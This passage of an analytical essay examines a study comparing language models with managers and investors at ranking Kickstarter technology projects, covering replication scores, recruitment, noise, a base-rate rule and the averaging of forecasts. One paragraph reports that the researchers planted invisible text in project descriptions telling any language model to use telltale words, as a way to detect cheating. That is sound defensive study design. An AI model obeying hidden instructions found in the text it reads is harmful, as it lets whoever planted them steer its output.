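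GPT-5 with high reasoning came first with a correlation of about 0.69, the same as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.74 to either 0.63 (the figure in the paper's text) or 0.65 (the figure in its correlation table). GPT-5 Mini, the runner-up in the main tournament, fell from 0.71 to 0.49.

| Model | Main tournament | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
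| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | 0.50 |

According to the paper, the top scores were lower because the second batch was harder. More of its projects had raised almost nothing, and it is difficult to predict which of two failed projects will raise less. Eight of the 26 projects raised less than $100, and in 15% of pairs the two totals were within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the main tournament.

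The second sample may have been somewhat harder for the models, but if it had been much harder, the average score should have dropped noticeably, and it barely moved. The five best models in the main tournament averaged 0.70 there and about 0.62 on the second sample, while the five worst rose from 0.33 to about 0.43. This is the usual pattern when luck has widened the gaps between scores, and it suggests that the best models would realistically score between 0.6 and 0.7 on this kind of task.

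A score can also shift between runs on the same projects, because models give somewhat different answers each time. In the main comparison, each model went through the tournament once. When the researchers ran four of the models ten times each on the second sample and pooled the answers, three of the scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 and one fell by 0.16.

The paper calls the order of the models moderately stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.54 between the two league tables. That's a fair description, but the correlation makes the agreement look a little stronger than it is. GPT-5 appears three times in each table at different reasoning settings, and its three versions gave nearly identical rankings of the second batch, so they were bound to rise or fall together.

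There is better evidence that some models really are stronger at this than others. Csaszar and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its results on three standard tests, and found a clear link only for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the level of an academic specialist. In the main tournament, the correlation between exam score and forecasting accuracy was about 0.57. Using the paper's published figures, the same calculation for the second sample gives about 0.78. If the differences between models had been mostly luck, the link would more likely have weakened in the second sample than strengthened. With 19 models, several of them closely related, this doesn't show that the reasoning measured by the exam is what makes a good forecaster, but it does make the high scores of GPT-5 and Gemini hard to dismiss as flukes.

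A high score might be less impressive than it looks if a simple rule, such as preferring physical gadgets to apps, would have done nearly as well. No people took part in the second test, so the models' accuracy has been checked on 56 projects but compared directly with people's on only 30.

If Expert 3 had scored 0.45 again on the new batch, the best models would have led by about 0.2. If Expert 3 had slipped back towards the investors' average of 0.28, as winners tend to, the lead would have been closer to 0.4. The researchers paid each investor $400, plus another $400 to the best performer, so testing this in a second round with three investors would have cost only $1,600.

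## Who the human forecasters were

Csaszar and colleagues tested two groups and chose neither for its record of picking startups. A second round with the same three investors would have shown whether Expert 3's score was a fluke. It would have revealed much less about how well experts in general do at this task, because the result depends on whom the researchers recruited.

### The managers

Of the 368 people recruited through Prolific, 346 managers remained in the crowd ranking. Each had to be a fully employed adult in the United States, speak fluent English, have managerial experience and report some experience of evaluating business alternatives. The consent form also lists a bachelor's degree as a requirement. Participants did not need an MBA, although Tech Times describes the managers as MBA-trained.

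The screening questions mixed relevant answers with irrelevant ones, a common way to stop people from guessing which answers would qualify them. One question asked what participants regularly did at work. The options included scheduling staff, running safety programmes and evaluating "alternative business opportunities", such as products, suppliers and ventures. A restaurant manager who often compares food suppliers could truthfully have ticked that last box. Another question asked which of several tools participants had used in the past year, including AngelList, a website for investing in startups. But Csaszar and colleagues don't list startup investing among their requirements. The managers are a reasonable sample of people who make ordinary business decisions, but few of them are likely to have chosen between startups before.

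They earned $7.50 for a survey listed on the consent form as taking 15 minutes. That is $30 an hour, a good rate for online research. An ordinary reader needs 10 to 13 minutes to read six summaries of 400 to 500 words. That leaves a few minutes to make three comparisons and write at least 50 words about each, so anyone who finished in 15 minutes must have skimmed.

The bonuses gave the managers little reason to try harder. The researchers promised a total of $225 to five people drawn at random from the most accurate 10%. Each manager made only three choices, so a person tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight. If all 346 managers had tossed coins, about 43 would have had perfect records, more than enough to fill the 35 places in the top 10%. If careful reading had raised a manager's chance of getting each pair right from 50% to 65%, the expected bonus would have risen by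 less than a dollar.

The consent form also defined accuracy strangely, as "how closely your probabilistic forecasts align with the collective wisdom of the crowd". The paper's main text describes the bonus only as rewarding accuracy after the outcomes were known. The managers never gave probabilities, so the definition may be left over from another survey. A manager who took it literally would try to guess what the other managers would choose, and would have a reason to suppress an unusual opinion even when it was right. This probably did little damage, because many participants will have read the form quickly, and some may have taken "the crowd" to mean the backers, in which case they were trying to predict the right thing.

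The researchers also tried to catch forecasters who cheated by using AI. They recorded keystrokes and pasting, and excluded anyone who pasted in an answer or typed faster than 100 words a minute. They also placed invisible text in the project descriptions instructing any language model to use certain telltale words. Together with the attention checks, these measures removed 22 people, or 6% of the total. A manager who consulted a chatbot on a phone and slowly retyped its answer could still have escaped detection. But help from a good model would have raised the crowd's score, so undetected cheating can't explain why the score was low.

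### How much of a crowd it was

The managers made 1,038 choices, an average of only 2.4 per pair of projects, or 1.2 for each order in which a pair was presented. Two or three people therefore decided whether the control ring beat the vacuum cleaner in the managers' tournament.

Adding up each project's wins removes much of the random error, but not the errors that most managers share. If managers tend to overrate apps that address a worthy social problem, for example, recruiting ten times as many managers would reduce the random error further but still leave those apps ranked too high.

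The 56% pairwise accuracy also describes the managers' pooled ranking, not a typical manager. Each manager's choices reflect opinions the managers share plus individual random error, which pooling reduces, so a single manager should on average be less accurate. The typical manager was probably right between 50% and 56% of the time. That is a poor result, but the managers may have spent two minutes on each project and had almost no incentive to spend longer.

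### The three investors

The three people the paper calls experts were current students or recent graduates of a highly ranked American MBA programme. Each had substantial earlier experience in at least one of investment banking, management consulting, venture capital, private equity (buying whole companies, usually established ones) and corporate development (handling acquisitions for a large firm). The paper joins these fields with "and/or", so it is possible that none of the three had worked in venture capital.

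All five jobs involve judging businesses, but bankers and consultants mostly work with established companies that have years of accounts to analyse. Very few of them have had to predict how many people will order a product that doesn't exist yet.

The investors had good reason to concentrate, since they were on camera and the best of them would double their $400 fee. Reading the 30 summaries once would take about an hour, before any sorting. The investors' scores are better evidence of what a person can do with these summaries than the managers' scores.

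The three forecasters worked alone and their scores were not combined, so they were not a panel, despite the Tech Times headline. The 0.45 that the announcements compared with Gemini's 0.74 is one person's score.

Three people are also too few to show how experts in general perform. If these three were a random sample of people with similar backgrounds, their average rank correlation of 0.28 would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.82 for the average of that whole population. An average at the low end would be worse than guessing, and one at the high end would beat every model in the study. Neither extreme is plausible, but a sample this small can't rule them out.

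A small sample is even less useful for finding exceptional people. The best of three randomly chosen people falls, on average, at the 75th percentile of their group, so we would expect about one in four investors like these to do better than Expert 3. If one in ten were outstanding at this task, a random sample of three would include none of them 73% of the time.

### Noise

The paper attributes much of the human forecasters' weaker performance to noise, which means unwanted variation in judgments of the same thing. A bathroom scale is noisy if it gives a different reading each time you step on it, even if the average is right, and biased if it always reads two kilograms too heavy. People are noisy judges because they disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments when they see the same case again.

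The tournament measured how much forecasters disagreed with one another, but not how consistent each forecaster was. No manager judged the same pair twice and each investor ranked the projects only once, so the results can't show how closely someone's judgments would have matched their own a week later. The investors did disagree with one another. Csaszar and colleagues describe the correlations among the investors' rankings as modest, similar to those between the investors' rankings and the top models', which ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58.

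Low agreement limits how accurate individuals can be, because two people who rank the same projects very differently can't both be close to the truth. It also means that a real panel would have done better than its average member, since some of the individual errors would cancel out. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much better. If a single judge's forecasts correlate a with the outcome, and any two judges' forecasts correlate r with each other, then for n judges

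panel's correlation with the outcome = a × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a is 0.28, the investors' average, and r is 0.3, three judges together would reach 0.38 and 20 judges would reach 0.48. Adding more people would never raise the figure above 0.51, because the judges share the remaining errors. The maximum would be 0.63 if r were 0.2, and 0.40 if r were 0.5.

A large panel of people like these three might therefore have scored about as well as the average model (0.51), and probably somewhat below the best models. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the 0.28 figure, which comes from only three people. But it suggests that the headline result about beating "panels" would have been much closer if the study had included a large panel.

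Disagreement among judges can also be informative. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) studied 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, about half of them from a single contest in Arizona. At least three of the 1,054 judges scored each startup separately on a scale from 1 to 7. About a third of the judges were former founders and another third were startup investors. Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges more later raised more money and earned higher revenues. They were also more likely to end in a successful sale or stock-market listing, and no more likely to fail.

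Gius argues that rivals can easily copy an idea everyone likes immediately, so the most valuable ideas will have both supporters and critics. Disagreement among the judges predicted success mainly for startups with unusual descriptions, which supports this argument. But some of the disagreement was confusion, since the judges' scores moved closer together after founders rewrote their applications in response to feedback.

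If Gius is right, averaging throws away useful information, and an investor who ranks a project far from everyone else may have noticed something the others missed. The argument probably matters less on Kickstarter, where a campaign lasts at most 60 days, so competitors have little time to copy it.

### How well experienced people pick ventures

It is hard to tell whether professional investors can recognise good startups, because their backing itself helps a company succeed by giving it money, advice and a better reputation. Researchers also rarely study the companies that investors reject, so they can't see how those companies would have done.

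*Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) studies a setting that largely avoids both problems. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people connected with the university who want to start a business. When someone joined, a staff member wrote a short, standardised summary of the idea and sent it to all the active mentors, 144 on average. Most were experienced founders or executives. Without meeting the founders, each mentor said whether they wanted to work with the venture. The service accepted nearly everyone regardless of the response, and founders never learned how many mentors had been interested.

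This design is similar to that of the Kickstarter tournament, since in both, experienced people read brief summaries in a uniform style. The researchers followed 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012 and checked in 2014 which of them had reached commercialisation, meaning regular sales of the intended product. About 22% had. The average venture attracted six interested mentors. Ventures with one standard deviation more interest were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach commercialisation, after allowing for sector, patents and other characteristics.

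The mentors could tell better ideas from worse ones, but only slightly. A rise of 3.8 points on a base of 22% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. The mentors were saying which ventures they would enjoy helping, and nobody had asked them to predict an outcome that was years away. One mentor reported volunteering "if the technology and/or the application is interesting to me".

Mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, particularly for ventures with patents or academic research behind them, but Scott and colleagues found no reliable relationship for consumer websites and apps, business software or consumer products. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 of the ventures and reaches the same conclusion.

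That is bad news for anyone who expects experience to have made a big difference in the tournament. Of its 30 projects, 17 were apps, websites or other software, and several of the rest were consumer gadgets. These are the kinds of business in which the MIT mentors showed no ability to pick winners from a summary. (Because the MIT analysis compares ventures within sectors, it can't show whether the mentors would have expected a gadget to raise more than an app.)

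Knowing the industry didn't seem to help. Most of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Scott and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is harmful, because each venture had only a few industry insiders among its potential mentors, and a small group gives a noisier average. They think the accuracy came from pooling the views of many people with different backgrounds.

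A much larger study, *Noise or Signal?* (Rietzler and Zhang, 2026), supports the last point. It covers 91,423 evaluations of 19,152 startups that applied between 2016 and 2024 to a global accelerator, a programme that gives young companies training and contacts. Evaluators were assigned to startups partly at random, so the researchers could compare single-profession panels with mixed ones. Among startups with high scores, the mixed panels' scores better predicted which companies would raise money and survive. Investors gave lower scores than entrepreneurs and executives did, and the professions paid attention to different things, such as the market or the team.

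By that standard, three people with MBA training and backgrounds in finance or consulting make a poor human benchmark, even as a group. Their training probably taught them to look for many of the same things. Adding an engineer, a shop owner and someone who had run a crowdfunding campaign might have improved the human forecast more than adding another three investors.

### Would seasoned investors have done better?

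Venture capitalists who are sceptical of the result can point out that the study denied them the methods they rely on. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) describes selection at one of the largest American accelerators backed by venture capital, where judges score written applications, interview founders in stages, revise their scores and then vote. According to Tech Times, investors surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in February 2026 still believed that AI can't take over assessing founders. That belief is not evidence that their own judgment is accurate, but investors who meet founders do learn things that no summary contains.

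There is better evidence that some people are much stronger forecasters than others. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Superforecasters are identified by the accuracy of their past forecasts, not by long careers in venture capital. If skill at judging new products varies anywhere near as much, three people chosen by their CVs are unlikely to include the best. To find the human equivalent of Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers could have a few hundred people rank one batch of campaigns and invite the top scorers back for the next.

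There is reason to think seasoned investors would have done little better. A venture capitalist may wait eight years to find out whether a decision was good, and by then dozens of other things have affected the result, so it is hard to learn from experience. Scott and colleagues cite two studies in which the assessments that venture capitalists and angel investors made when funding a company were only weakly related to how it later performed. Those studies covered only companies that had received funding, which makes the investors look worse than they are, just as admission tests look less useful if you examine only the students who got in. Even so, the studies show no sign that investors have a large advantage. Peterson's earlier research on entrepreneurs also showed that experience does not always help.

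Venture capitalists also spend their careers judging whether a company could be worth a billion dollars in ten years, which is a different question from the one in the study. A product that delights 3,000 keyboard enthusiasts usually doesn't interest them. An investor who applied those standards to the 30 summaries might well have ranked the control ring in the bottom half.

Experienced venture investors would probably have beaten the 0.28 average of the three experts in the study, if only because they have read more pitches. The best of a large group would likely have beaten Expert 3. I would be surprised if experienced investors typically scored near 0.6 to 0.7, the range that seems realistic for the best models, but no one has tested this.

 

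The strongest human forecasters for this contest may be consultants who manage Kickstarter campaigns for a living and backers who have pledged to hundreds of projects, rather than investors. They see within weeks how each campaign ends, so they get the quick and frequent feedback that venture capitalists lack. The researchers told each model to act as an expert crowdfunding analyst, but they did not recruit any people who do that job.

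## What the models may have known that the people did not use

Someone who runs Kickstarter campaigns for a living would know that gadgets raise far more there than apps do. Ranking the 30 projects by that fact alone would probably have beaten the best of the three investors and more than half of the models. The leading models did better still, so they must have picked up something else as well, but the simple rule leaves less for theories about machine reasoning to explain.

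### The three explanations

Csaszar and colleagues suggest that a language model might have three advantages over a person: it can weigh many weak signals together, it has been trained on a broad range of text, and it is more consistent. Csaszar told Michigan Ross much the same, adding that "no human has as much time to think about each project".

The difference in time was certainly large. Each model wrote about 300 words before each of its 870 verdicts, or about 260,000 words in all. Each project appeared in 58 of those analyses. An investor who spent two hours on the packet would have had four minutes per project. Some of the models' advantage could therefore come from effort that a patient person could match.

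But in the tests where the researchers varied the models' effort, the scores changed little. GPT-5 scored 0.67 at its low reasoning setting, 0.71 at its default and 0.69 at its high setting. On the second sample it scored 0.66, 0.65 and 0.69. Pooling ten runs of four other models didn't help on average either. These results suggest that more thinking of the same kind no longer helped the models. They don't rule out an advantage from time, since GPT-5 went through all 870 comparisons even at its low setting.

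Breadth is harder to test, because even the smallest of the 19 models has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Comparing the models with one another can't show how much this helps them against people, just as comparing professional basketball players would understate how much height matters.

Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, so the researchers could easily have measured its consistency by counting how often its choice changed with the order. They don't report that count. Consistent judgments can still be mediocre forecasts, though. The rankings of the two Claude models correlated 0.93 with each other but only about 0.35 with the outcome.

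The paper's correlation table also contains some evidence that random inconsistency was not the managers' main problem. The managers' crowd ranking correlated 0.73 with that of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, the lowest-scoring model, and 0.62 or 0.63 with those of the three models with the next-lowest scores (Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Claude models). All four models' rankings correlated about twice as strongly with the managers' ranking as with the outcome, or more.

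In the standard theory of measurement error, the crowd ranking's correlation of 0.73 with another ranking means that at least 0.73², or 53%, of the variation in the crowd ranking was not random. Removing all the random error would raise the crowd's score from 0.19 to at most 0.19 / 0.73 = 0.26. These figures are rough, since a correlation based on 30 projects is not very precise. But they suggest that the managers as a group had a fairly definite idea of which projects would raise money, that the idea was largely wrong, and that several of the models shared it.

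Noise may explain a lot of the error in one manager's choices or one investor's ranking, but it can't explain much of the gap between the crowd and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the exam scores show

Csaszar and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with their scores on three standard tests: Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Only the scores on Humanity's Last Exam were clearly linked to accuracy. The researchers concluded that strategic foresight is "a test of synthesis rather than retrieval".

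The paper reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the score on Humanity's Last Exam, about eight percentage points, goes with an increase of roughly 0.15 in rank correlation. That coefficient, 0.154 before rounding, comes from a regression that includes all three tests. With Humanity's Last Exam alone, the coefficient is 0.084, and the exam accounts for 32% of the variation between models.

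Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The larger one applies to two models with the same scores on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench but different scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Few such pairs exist, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others (the correlations between the three tests range from 0.73 to 0.89 across these 19 models). The smaller number, 0.08, estimates how much better a model with a higher exam score is likely to forecast, without holding the other two scores equal.

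The paper doesn't repeat its regressions on the second sample of 26 later projects. The link with Humanity's Last Exam was even stronger in that sample, and the links with the other two tests were stronger too. The left-hand column below comes from the paper's regressions, and the right-hand column shows the same calculation for the second sample.

| Test | Correlation with accuracy, main tournament | Correlation with accuracy, second sample |
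|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.20 | 0.54 |

With 19 models, a correlation above about 0.46 is significant at the 0.05 level. In the second sample, the correlations for all three tests exceed that threshold. Humanity's Last Exam still predicts foresight best, but the claim that factual knowledge and programming ability don't predict it no longer holds.

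MMLU-Pro was also unlikely to predict anything among the stronger models, because it has become too easy for them. Twelve of the 19 models scored between 83% and 88%. The same 12 ranged from 10.5% to 26.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a wider spread that makes any relationship much easier to detect.

Humanity's Last Exam also tests knowledge as well as reasoning. Its specialist questions usually require specialist facts, and a model without those facts can't reason its way to the answer. Michigan Ross describes the exam as a measure of graduate-level knowledge, and Csaszar himself says there that prediction "requires a broad set of knowledge". That view is close to the opposite of the paper's conclusion, and it fits the data equally well.

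The comparison closest to an experiment is between GPT-5's three entries, which differ only in the amount of reasoning. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increases GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 18.4% to 26.5%, slightly more than one standard deviation. If reasoning explained the link between exam scores and forecasting, GPT-5's rank correlation should have risen by about 0.09, or by 0.16 using the larger coefficient. It rose by 0.02 in the main tournament and 0.03 in the second sample.

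The 19 models come from only six companies, which also weakens the regression. Five are OpenAI's, and four of those rank near the top in both forecasting and exams. Without OpenAI's models, the correlation between exam score and accuracy in the main tournament falls from 0.57 to roughly 0.3, which could easily be chance. But in the second sample it stays at about 0.8 without them, so the relationship is probably real.

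Several results in the main tournament seem to conflict with the idea that more capable models forecast better. The two Claude models ranked near the bottom, although Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest MMLU-Pro score. The small Gemma model beat the large one, and DeepSeek's chat model beat its reasoning model, which scored more than twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam.

Most of these oddities went away in the second sample. The larger Gemma beat the smaller one by 0.44 to 0.38, DeepSeek's reasoning version beat the chat version by 0.58 to 0.51, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 0.51, about average. Only Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.41, stayed well below what its exam scores would suggest. So the reversals in the main tournament were probably luck, and more capable models do seem to forecast better. We can't tell from these tests whether that is because they reason better or because they know more.

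### One fact about Kickstarter

Csaszar and colleagues list base-rate neglect among the common failings of human judgment. A base rate is how often something happens across a whole class of cases. People tend to neglect base rates when they have a vivid story in front of them, such as a 500-word summary of a startup. The six criteria that the forecasters received also directed attention to the details of each project, such as how real the problem is and how credible the team is, and none covered how well projects of that type usually do.

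The paper's list of projects makes it possible to calculate how well a forecaster would have done with base rates alone, which the paper doesn't report. Of the 30 technology projects in the main tournament, Kickstarter's subcategories listed 17 as apps, web projects or software. The other 13 were physical products. The base-rate rule is to rank all 13 physical products above the other 17 projects.

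The rule applies to 221 of the 435 pairs, those that match one of the 13 physical products with one of the 17 other projects. The eight projects that raised the most money were all physical, so the rule gets all 136 of their comparisons right. Out of 17 comparisons for each of the other five, it gets 15 right for a 3D-printing product, 12 for a camera slider, 10 each for a travel lock and a bottle opener, and 9 for an off-grid battery. The total is 192 out of 221, or 87%.

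The rule gives no prediction for the remaining 214 pairs, in which both projects are of the same type. For example, two of the 17 apps and software projects were basketball apps, one of which raised $15,600 and the other $10. Tossing a coin would get half of these pairs right on average. Excluding one pair that tied at $10, the rule and the coin together would get about 298 of 434 pairs right, or 69%, compared with 67% for Expert 3.

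The rule's rank correlation depends on how ties are handled. If the 13 products share one rank and the other 17 projects share another, the correlation is 0.63. But the investors had to rank the projects from 1 to 30 without ties. Someone who knew only the rule would have to order the projects within each group at random, which adds error and lowers the correlation to 0.54 on average. That is the fairer figure to compare with Expert 3's 0.45. A ranking made this way would beat Expert 3's about nine times in ten.

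The second sample has 14 physical products and 12 other projects. The rule correctly orders 140 of the 168 pairs that contain one of each, and 67% of all pairs. Its rank correlation is 0.58 when tied projects share a rank and 0.50 when ties are broken at random. The 19 models averaged 0.51 in the main tournament and 0.50 in the second sample, so a rule based on a single fact about Kickstarter did about as well as a typical language model that read every summary.

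### Could anyone have known it in advance?

The rule in this calculation was chosen after the results of both samples were public. Anyone who searches a finished list for a pattern will find one, and most patterns found that way fail on new data. So it matters whether the rule was available before the forecasters made their predictions at the end of October 2025.

It was, and it had been for years. *Number of projects per kickstarter category* contains counts taken from Kickstarter's own category pages on 3 January 2018. Excluding campaigns that were still live, the shares that had reached their funding goals were:

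| Subcategory | Closed projects | Share funded |
|---|---|---|
| Camera equipment | 421 | 47% |
| DIY electronics | 902 | 46% |
| Sound | 683 | 42% |
| 3D printing | 683 | 36% |
| Hardware | 3,643 | 33% |
| Wearables | 1,208 | 32% |
| Gadgets | 3,015 | 29% |
| Fabrication tools | 244 | 27% |
| Software | 3,006 | 12% |
| Web | 3,845 | 7% |
| Apps | 6,278 | 6% |

The eight physical subcategories have a combined rate of 34%, compared with 8% for the other three. The worst physical subcategory did more than twice as well as software.

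A project with a tiny goal can succeed without raising much money, but the researchers included only projects with goals of at least $10,000, so every funded project in the tournament raised at least that much. Nine of the 13 physical products reached their goals, compared with two of the other 17 projects, and one of those two exceeded its goal by only $100.

The 2018 table also allows a test that relies much less on hindsight. A forecaster who put the subcategories in the order shown above, with camera equipment first and apps last, and shuffled the projects within each one would have averaged a rank correlation of 0.54 in the main tournament and 0.56 in the second sample. The decision to use subcategories still comes after the fact, but the order comes from data that were almost eight years old.

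A forecaster could have found similar information outside that table. Kicktraq's *What makes a Kickstarter campaign kick?* explains that apps do poorly on the platform because a free app often does the same job already, and gives website projects a success rate of 8%. Chang's article for Digital Trends lists apps among the least successful kinds of project and reports that successful 3D-printing and wearables projects had raised a median of more than $57,000.

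The more general statistics are less helpful. Kickstarter's own figures from 2024 put the success rate for technology at 23%, compared with 41% across the site, and don't break technology into subcategories. The Hustle's *What are your chances of successfully raising money on Kickstarter?* uses data from 2009 to 2019 and puts technology at 20%, although successful technology projects raised $92,000 on average. Someone who had seen only these numbers would think that technology projects usually fail but raise a lot when they succeed, and wouldn't learn that most of the successful ones are physical products.

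Articles and data like these had been on the web long before the models' training ended, so the models could have learned the rule. Their prompt also gave them a cue to use it by mentioning crowdfunding at the start, which the managers' introduction did not do. People used to thinking about startups often prefer software instead, because it costs almost nothing to copy and can grow very fast.

The scores limit how far the people can have used the rule. The crowd got about 243 pairs right. If the managers had consistently ranked physical products above apps, 192 of those would have come from mixed pairs, leaving 51 correct out of the other 213. That is 24%, far worse than tossing a coin, so they must have ranked many apps above physical products. For Expert 3, the same calculation leaves 99 of 213, or 46%. Expert 3 therefore either misjudged more of the mixed pairs than the rule does, or was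 no better than chance at comparing physical products with each other and apps with each other.

### What the best models added

The leading models can't have relied on the rule alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro got roughly 343 pairs right. Even if it had got all 221 mixed pairs right, it would have needed to get 122 of the 213 same-type pairs right, or 57%. If it only matched the rule on the mixed pairs, which seems more realistic, it got about 71% of the same-type pairs right.

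A forecaster who strictly followed the rule that gadgets beat apps would need a rank correlation of about 0.5 within each type to reach Gemini's overall 0.74. That takes skill beyond the rule, but less than a reader might infer from the 0.74 alone. On the second sample, GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 0.69 and Gemini scored 0.63, against 0.50 for the shuffled rule.

The models' advantage over the rule is clearest in value capture. The rule puts 13 products in a tie for the top five places. Choosing five of them at random captures 42% of the available money on average. The chance of including both the control ring and the vacuum cleaner, which together raised most of the money, is about one in eight. Eleven of the models captured more than 83%. In the second sample, the rule captures 37% on average. Knowing that gadgets do better than apps would help someone funding a few projects, but most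 of the value lies in knowing which gadgets to choose.

The managers' crowd ranking captured twice as much as the rule would have. The managers seem to have recognised outstanding products without realising how poorly the average app does.

Other research supports the idea that ordinary people have useful instincts about crowdfunding. Shemesh, in *The Role of Soft Information in Crowdfunding*, found that ratings of live Kickstarter campaigns by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted fundraising success better than an algorithm did. The algorithm used only structured data, such as numbers and categories, while the raters could also respond to cues that don't fit in a table. A language model can read, so it isn't limited to structured data. But the result is a reason to doubt that the people in the tournament did badly because people in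 general have no feel for what backers want. They may have done badly because they lacked the context or the pictures.

Older statistical methods, which involve nothing resembling strategic thought, also predict fairly well. Groemer (2016), in *Crowd Data*, analysed more than 14,000 Kickstarter projects from the summer and autumn of 2015. His models predicted success or failure with 78.5% accuracy using only attributes fixed before launch, including the description, the rewards and the founder's social media network. That figure is not directly comparable with Gemini's 79%, which came from choosing between two projects, where guessing gives 50%. Most Kickstarter projects fail (63% in The Hustle's data), so always predicting failure would be right well over half the time. Groemer's methods also used the rewards, which the tournament's forecasters couldn't see.

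The tournament lacks a comparison of this kind on its own projects. Fitting a simple statistical formula to a few thousand earlier campaigns and applying it to the same 30 summaries would show how much of the models' accuracy requires a language model.

The study's existing records could also show whether the models used the base rate. The researchers archived the predictions, so separating each model's mixed pairs from its same-type pairs would take an afternoon. The models and the managers also wrote an analysis for every comparison. Counting how often each group mentioned that apps rarely raise much would provide some evidence, though a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

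A better test would be to rerun the managers' survey with a sentence at the top giving the share of Kickstarter projects that had reached their goals: about 8% for apps, web and software, and 34% for physical technology products. If the crowd's rank correlation rose from 0.19 to near 0.5, this easily learned fact would explain most of the gap between the managers and the average model. If the correlation barely changed, the case for a deeper difference in judgment would be much stronger.

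## Whether adding a human makes the forecast worse

A manager who knew how little most apps raise on Kickstarter would probably have ranked the 30 projects better. But that manager would have done little to improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast, because the model had very likely learned the same fact in training. A person can improve a model's forecast only by contributing something the model lacks, and only if that contribution helps the forecast more than the accompanying mistakes hurt it.

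People can mean at least three different things by adding a human to a forecast:

- A person and a model forecast separately, and someone averages the two results afterwards.
- A person sees the model's forecast and then makes the final one.
- A model makes the choice, and a person can veto it.

Csaszar and colleagues warn that when a model is already much better than people, "inserting human judgment as a final filter can degrade performance". They call this danger an augmentation trap. The tournament tested only averaging human and model forecasts, whereas a final filter is closer to a veto. Csaszar and colleagues add that people who work with a model during the forecast might get different results.

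In the University of Michigan's announcement, Smelser attributes the loss of accuracy to "idiosyncratic noise and error" introduced by human judgment. The paper's results suggest a different explanation.

### What the researchers averaged

To combine two forecasters, the researchers rescaled each forecaster's scores to the same average and spread, added them, and ranked the projects by the total. Three other ways of combining rankings gave similar results.

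Suppose Gemini ranks a project 3rd and Expert 3 ranks it 13th. Its average rank is 8th, so it falls behind a project that both ranked 6th. If Gemini was right to rank the first project higher, averaging has introduced a mistake that wasn't in Gemini's ranking.

| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 | about 0.69 |
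| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Expert 3 | 0.67 |
| Expert 3 alone | 0.45 |

Of the 253 possible pairs, only Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together beat Gemini alone. Their lead of 0.03 is not statistically significant, and luck could easily account for it because the pair was singled out from so many after the results were in. The researchers also combined all the models, all the people, and everyone together, and each combination scored below Gemini alone.

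The paper gives no p-value for the drop from 0.74 to 0.67. A standard test for comparing two overlapping correlations gives roughly 0.26, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The p-value may be even higher, because the same test gives a lower value than the paper's bootstrap when applied to Gemini and Expert 3. The result that gave rise to the phrase "augmentation trap" is therefore weak evidence that averaging even these two rankings makes the forecast worse.

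The researchers pooled ten runs of the same model, which brought no gain on average, to see whether a cheap model could replace an expensive one. The best pooled score was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a single run of GPT-5 with high reasoning. They explain this with a formula for how many independent forecasts a set of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between them. Ten runs that correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.1 independent runs.

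### Why the average scored lower

The formula for a panel of investors assumed that its members were equally accurate. A more general version covers two forecasters who differ. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlation of each forecast with the outcome, and let r₁₂ be the correlation of the two forecasts with each other. If both are on the same scale and have equal weight, then

accuracy of the average = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 × (1 + r₁₂))

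As with a panel, averaging helps less when the forecasters agree more closely. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, so the results below are estimates.

The formula implies that Gemini's and Expert 3's rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58, given values of 0.74 for Gemini, 0.45 for Expert 3 and 0.67 for their average. That is plausible, since it is the top of the range the paper gives for correlations between the investors and the best models.

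At that level of agreement, a partner would have needed an accuracy of about 0.575 to improve on Gemini's 0.74. None of the people came close. But a partner who agreed with Gemini less could have improved on it with much lower accuracy. The table shows what would have happened if Expert 3 had been just as accurate but agreed with Gemini less.

| Correlation between the two rankings | Accuracy a partner needs to help | Equal average with a partner at 0.45 | Best-weighted average with the same partner |
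|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.58 | 0.575 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

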